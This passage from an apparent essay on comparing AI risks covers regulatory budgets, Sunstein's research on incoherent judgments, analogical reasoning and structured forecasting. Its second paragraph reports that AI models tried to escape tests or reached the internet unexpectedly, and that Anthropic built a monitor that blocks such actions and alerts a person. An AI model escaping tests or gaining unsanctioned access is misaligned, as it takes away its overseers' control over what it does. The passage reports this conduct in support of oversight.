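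Another dispute concerns a second Anthropic document, its "frontier compliance framework". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a claim by the critic Nathan Calvin that the framework contains nothing binding about internal use. Stelling and colleagues explain that Californian law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use, and that the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's document would give the state little to enforce on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin's wider criticisms with a list of costly safety decisions, including the delay of Mythos.

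After the incidents, Anthropic built a program that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The incidents also led it to raise its rating of alignment risk inside organisations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic treated what the models did in tests as evidence about what they might do in internal use, as one would expect from a developer applying a single mental model of AI to both.

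## When judging case by case is reasonable, and what improves it

People usually judge AI systems one at a time. A company assesses the AI it uses to screen job applicants without thinking about AI in power grids, and most people never have to rank the two. This saves effort and may do no harm if nobody needs to combine the judgements. But an institution that divides one budget between several risks has to combine them.

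### The argument from costly incoherence

Suppose a regulator spends £4 million a year on two risks. The figures are invented.

| | Shop chatbots | Grid controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm a year before any spending | £4 million | £50 million |
| Harm prevented by each £1 million spent | £0.5 million | £5 million |
| Current spending | £3 million | £1 million |

The regulator is spending £2 to prevent each £1 of harm from chatbots, when it could prevent £1 of harm from grid controllers for 20p. Its spending now prevents £6.5 million of harm. If it moved £2 million from chatbots to grid controllers, it would prevent £15.5 million.

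The argument has three premises:

1. The regulator can move money from one risk to the other.
2. A pound of harm matters equally in both settings.
3. Spending prevents more harm per pound in one setting than in the other.

If all three are true, the regulator could reduce total harm without spending more, though some people might lose. If the same million households use both the chatbots and the electricity, each loses £1 of protection on average and gains £10. If the chatbot customers live somewhere else, they lose while other people gain, and the regulator has to decide whether that is fair.

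The waste may be large. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) discusses the American comparison of costs per life-year, which suggested that the same money could save 60,000 more lives a year. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling rejects the second premise, arguing that two risks of equal size may deserve different treatment if, for example, people chose to run only one of them. Sunstein and his co-authors accept some of her criticisms, but think that even crude comparisons help people notice a senseless pattern, as long as nobody treats the final numbers as decisive.

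### Whether the losses are real

Arkes and colleagues searched the literature and found little evidence that incoherence is harmful. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which it had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents named ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the rules of probability.

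Arkes and his co-authors also question whether people with more coherent beliefs have more accurate ones. They cite a study by Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) of beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer. They report that the 125 participants were academics, almost all of them economists, and that the consistency of their estimates had no correlation with accuracy. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This study covered only one group and one topic, though, and other studies have found that more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

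Arkes and his co-authors acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Their searches also have limited bearing on the regulator. Someone with circular preferences loses money only if another person exploits them, whereas the regulator can waste money without being exploited, and other people bear the loss. Those people may never complain, because people who suffer a blackout can't see that a different budget would have prevented it.

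Arkes and his co-authors also object that checking for consistency takes too long. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs, which make 4,498,500 pairs. They say that checking one pair a second for eight hours a day would take over six years. It would actually take about 156 days, which is still impractical. Checking pairs would also miss conflicts that appear only when three or more beliefs are considered together. The objection is much weaker for an institution with a short list. A regulator responsible for 30 uses of AI has only 435 pairs to compare.

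An apparent inconsistency can also come from following a sensible rule. Arkes and his co-authors borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest declines the last apple in a basket but would have taken one if there had been two. His taste for apples hasn't changed, and he is following a rule against taking the last one. A regulator might likewise follow a rule of spending more to reduce risks that people can't avoid, such as blackouts. Its critics should ask what rules it follows before calling it incoherent.

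Arkes and his co-authors do value consistency where it serves a purpose, such as fairness in court. They describe an experiment in which legal professionals and law students read files on rape cases with DNA evidence against the defendant. Some files gave the reliability of the DNA test as conditional probabilities, and others as natural frequencies, such as how many innocent people in 100,000 would match. When the files gave probabilities, 45% of the professionals and 55% of the students found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% and 33% when they gave frequencies. Only 27 professionals took part, but the larger gap among the 127 students makes chance a less likely explanation.

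If defendants deserve equal treatment, courts should present such evidence in the same way each time. Similarly, two companies with equally risky systems can reasonably expect a regulator to impose the same duties on both, even if treating them differently wouldn't waste money.

### Agreement on cases without agreement on theory

Courts have long judged case by case, often by comparing a new case with an old one. *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) describes this comparison in five steps. Suppose a regulator has required employers to let rejected job applicants ask for a human review, and must now decide how to regulate a program that ranks applicants for rented flats.

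1. The old case has certain features. The hiring screen rejects people, learns from past decisions and gives no reasons.
2. The new case shares some of them and may add others. The housing program works in the same way, but its users are small landlords.
3. The law already treats the old case in a certain way, by requiring a review.
4. Some principle explains why. Perhaps anyone refused something important should be able to have a person look again.
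5. The new case falls under the same principle, so landlords must offer a review too.

The fourth step is the hardest. The regulator might instead have required reviews because large employers can easily afford them, and that principle would exempt small landlords.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, defends decisions of this kind. He argues that people can agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. One official may support human review because it catches mistakes, and another because they find it degrading for a machine to make the final decision. They can decide about the landlords without settling which of them is right. Sunstein thinks such agreements make society more stable and let people with different values show each other respect.

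Some legal theorists reject analogical reasoning altogether. Alexander (1996), in *Bad beginnings*, calls its use in law a fantasy. A sceptic could say that the principle in the fourth step decides the new case by itself, so the comparison adds nothing. Rigoni (2014) replies that the objections to analogy apply at least as well to theories based on strict rules, and that those theories don't account for how judges distinguish a new case from an old one. On either view, a regulator should state its principle and check whether it would accept the same principle elsewhere, so it doesn't need to settle this dispute.

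Sunstein's defence works best for yes-or-no decisions. Officials can agree that landlords must offer a review without agreeing on whether housing programs or grid controllers should get the next £1 million. They probably don't need a theory to agree that a national blackout is worse than a late parcel, but closer choices require a common measure of harm.

Judging case by case seems reasonable when the cases don't compete for the same money or staff and mistakes come to light soon enough to correct. An institution that has to rank risks across settings also needs a way to compare the options it must choose between, though it doesn't need a complete theory of value.

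### Cases judged alone and together

Sunstein and colleagues tested whether comparing cases changes people's verdicts. They recruited 1,035 jury-eligible Texans. Participants each read about a lawsuit against a large company and decided how severely to punish the company, either on a rating scale or in dollars. They then read about a lawsuit over a different kind of harm, said which company deserved more punishment, and judged the second company too. In one pair of lawsuits, one was about a child who needed hospital treatment after a safety cap failed, and the other was about repainted cars sold to a leasing agency as new.

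For physical injuries, the median award averaged $1 million when people judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial loss. Awards for financial losses did not change significantly. Participants were also willing to pay more for a public health programme if they had just read about an environmental one.

Sunstein and his co-authors' explanation is that people who see a single case compare it with others of the same kind. An eagle seems large and a cabin small, although nobody thinks eagles are bigger than cabins. In the same way, a system that screens job applicants might seem dangerous for office software, while one that controls a power grid seems ordinary for industrial machinery. If assessors rate each within its own category, the ratings may not show which is riskier.

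Institutions can make the same mistake. Sunstein and his co-authors found that the maximum American penalty for a serious breach of workplace safety rules was $7,000, while the maximum for illegally importing a wild bird was $25,000. They concede that agencies might offset this difference through enforcement, but doubt that agencies do.

Part of the problem is turning a moral judgement into a number. In earlier research by some of the same authors, different social groups largely agreed on how to rank injury cases, but mock juries sometimes gave awards for the same case that differed by a factor of 100 or more, even after discussing it. An organisation that wants to know which AI uses worry its assessors might therefore learn more by asking them to rank the uses before asking for scores or budgets.

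Sunstein and his co-authors think people reach better verdicts when they compare cases, because they then take account of differences between kinds of harm. This is plausible for the child and the leasing agency. But the experiment had no correct award to check either kind of verdict against, and Arkes and his co-authors know of no study that has measured how much such reversals harm people.

A joint verdict also depends on the choice of comparison. Suppose an assessor rates the risk of a hiring screen at 6 out of 10 on its own, 4 beside a grid controller and 8 beside a shop chatbot. A company that wanted a low rating would ask for the grid controller. Sunstein and his co-authors oppose showing juries a few comparison cases, partly because lawyers could manipulate which cases are shown and partly because a full set would overwhelm the jurors. An organisation assessing AI could vary the comparisons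 at random and check whether the rating stabilises.

Comparing cases can also lead people to give a difference too much weight. A hiring screen that denies thousands of people a job may look trivial next to a grid controller that might injure someone, because the screen does no physical harm. That judgement could be wrong if the injury is very unlikely and the lost jobs are almost certain. People may not have a stable ranking of such different harms, and social groups may rank them differently.

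For these reasons, Sunstein and his co-authors don't propose a complete ranking of all harms. They write that "Coherence is not a trumping value", and would tolerate some incoherence if the alternative were consistently biased judges. They mainly suggest a commission that compares penalties across categories and corrects the worst anomalies. An AI regulator could similarly let separate teams rate the systems they know, then ask the teams to explain any pair of systems whose relative ranking looks indefensible.

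### Several analogies with their limits stated

A regulator can also try to improve the judgements before comparing them. Researchers have studied three aids that use analogies, though none of the studies below tested its method on judgements of AI risk.

Every analogy leaves something out, so one suggestion is to use several. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, found that medical students often misunderstood blood circulation because they had learned to compare it with household plumbing. The students knew that blood vessels stretch, unlike pipes. But they still tended to treat narrow vessels as the only obstacle to blood flow, and to ignore the effort needed to stretch the vessels and accelerate the blood at every heartbeat.

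Such misconceptions occurred even when teachers and textbooks had stressed that an analogy was inadequate, so a warning may not be enough. Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more optimistic about imperfect analogies, such as comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen, provided that the teacher recognises their shortcomings. But the student has to avoid the mistake, and the medical students often failed to.

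Spiro and his co-authors recommend adding further analogies, each chosen to correct something that an earlier one gets wrong or leaves out. Someone who compares a language model to an employee could add a comparison with a car part that has the same defect in every vehicle, because copies of a model tend to share their mistakes. A comparison with an open tap could illustrate how fast mistakes accumulate until somebody intervenes.

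The evidence for this advice is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Spiro and his co-authors drew their examples of misconceptions from open-ended discussions with medical students, but illustrated the remedy by explaining how muscle fibres produce force. An illustration can show that the method is workable, but not that it reduces students' mistakes. Shute (1996) treats the advantage of multiple analogies as an intriguing suggestion, and notes that the warnings about analogies may apply more to complex knowledge than to simple concepts.

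Several analogies are also harder to keep in mind than one, as Spiro and his co-authors acknowledge. An assessor who has three may choose whichever supports the answer they prefer. Writing down what each analogy is for would help. The car-part analogy, for example, is meant to explain shared defects and is no guide to whether a model can follow instructions.

### Comparing cases before a decision

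The evidence is better for comparing two cases to find a shared principle. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiating strategies to beginners in three experiments. Those who compared cases did better than those who studied no cases. They also did markedly better than those who studied the same two cases separately. In the third experiment, the more help people had with the comparison, the more often they used the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation.

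In an earlier experiment, reported in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) found that business students who compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy as students who received the cases separately. They found a similar result with teams in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (2003), where teams that studied the cases separately did no better than teams with no training. An organisation therefore can't assume that its staff will learn from past incidents just by reading about them one after another.

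The aim of this kind of comparison is to find what two cases have in common and apply it to a third, rather than to decide which of two companies deserves more punishment. Suppose a hiring screen rejects good applicants because it learned from a time when the firm hired few women, and a grid controller fails in a cold winter because it learned from mild ones. The systems look nothing alike, but in both cases the past data did not match present conditions. Someone who notices this might then ask whether a research agent has ever worked on the kind of experiment it is about to run.

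The method may not work as well for spotting risks as for negotiating. In the negotiation experiments, the researchers already knew a good strategy and could check whether people used it. Rattley's *Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training* found that several kinds of short training with examples worked for negotiation, but found limited support for such training for making people aware of ethical issues. Assessing AI may be closer to spotting ethical issues, because an assessor has to notice a problem that nobody has mentioned.

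### Structured analogies in forecasting

Forecasters can use analogies more systematically. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) proposes a procedure in which experts list as many similar past cases as they can and rate how similar each is to the present one. They then match the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator, rather than the experts, derives the forecast from these answers. This makes it harder for experts to list their analogies and then fall back on a hunch.

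Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict what the parties would decide.

| Method | Forecasts that were correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Experts without the procedure | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The figure for guessing comes from Innovations Report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, which describes related work by the same researchers. The 14-point improvement from structured analogies is useful, although more than half the forecasts were still wrong. The 60% is harder to interpret because experts who could think of two analogies and had experienced one of them may have already known more about the conflict, or may have been judging an easier one. Working together did not improve the experts' forecasts.

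Without the procedure, experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of high-confidence forecasts were correct, compared with 41% of low-confidence ones. There were only 103 forecasts, so the gap could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust confident experts more.

The procedure would probably suit some questions about AI better than others. A forecaster predicting whether a company will obey a new rule can find many past cases in which companies did or didn't. There are few cases for predicting whether a research agent will cause a catastrophe, and people disagree about which of them are similar.

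### When assessors agree on a mistaken answer

A procedure can make assessors more consistent with each other but less accurate. Suppose the true chance that a grid controller fails badly within ten years is 20%, and four assessors estimate it with and without a shared list of analogies. The list contains only machines that fail one at a time, so it leaves out the chance that many copies of the controller fail together.

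| | Estimates | Average | Bias² | Noise² | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 8%, 16%, 24%, 32% | 20% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| With the list | 4%, 4%, 6%, 6% | 5% | 225 | 1 | 226 |

Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth, and the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates, which is the noise. The shared list removed nearly all the noise but almost tripled the average squared error. A noise audit would make the second set of estimates look much better, although the average of the first set was exactly right.

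The medical students are a real example of shared teaching leading to a shared mistake. Green and Armstrong's own method shows that the wording of a question can also affect which analogies people choose. They applied it to global warming, and Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". Green and Armstrong had described the situation as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". A search for similar cases is likely to turn up other alarms, and the false ones may be easiest to remember. Experts could follow every later step correctly and agree with each other, but their forecast would still depend on how somebody first described the problem.

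An organisation can reduce this danger by asking each assessor to list analogies before seeing anyone else's. It can also run the procedure twice with different descriptions of the same system. If "automation of the grid" and "software with authority over the grid" lead assessors to different past cases and different forecasts, they should find out which of those cases really resemble the system before giving a final forecast.
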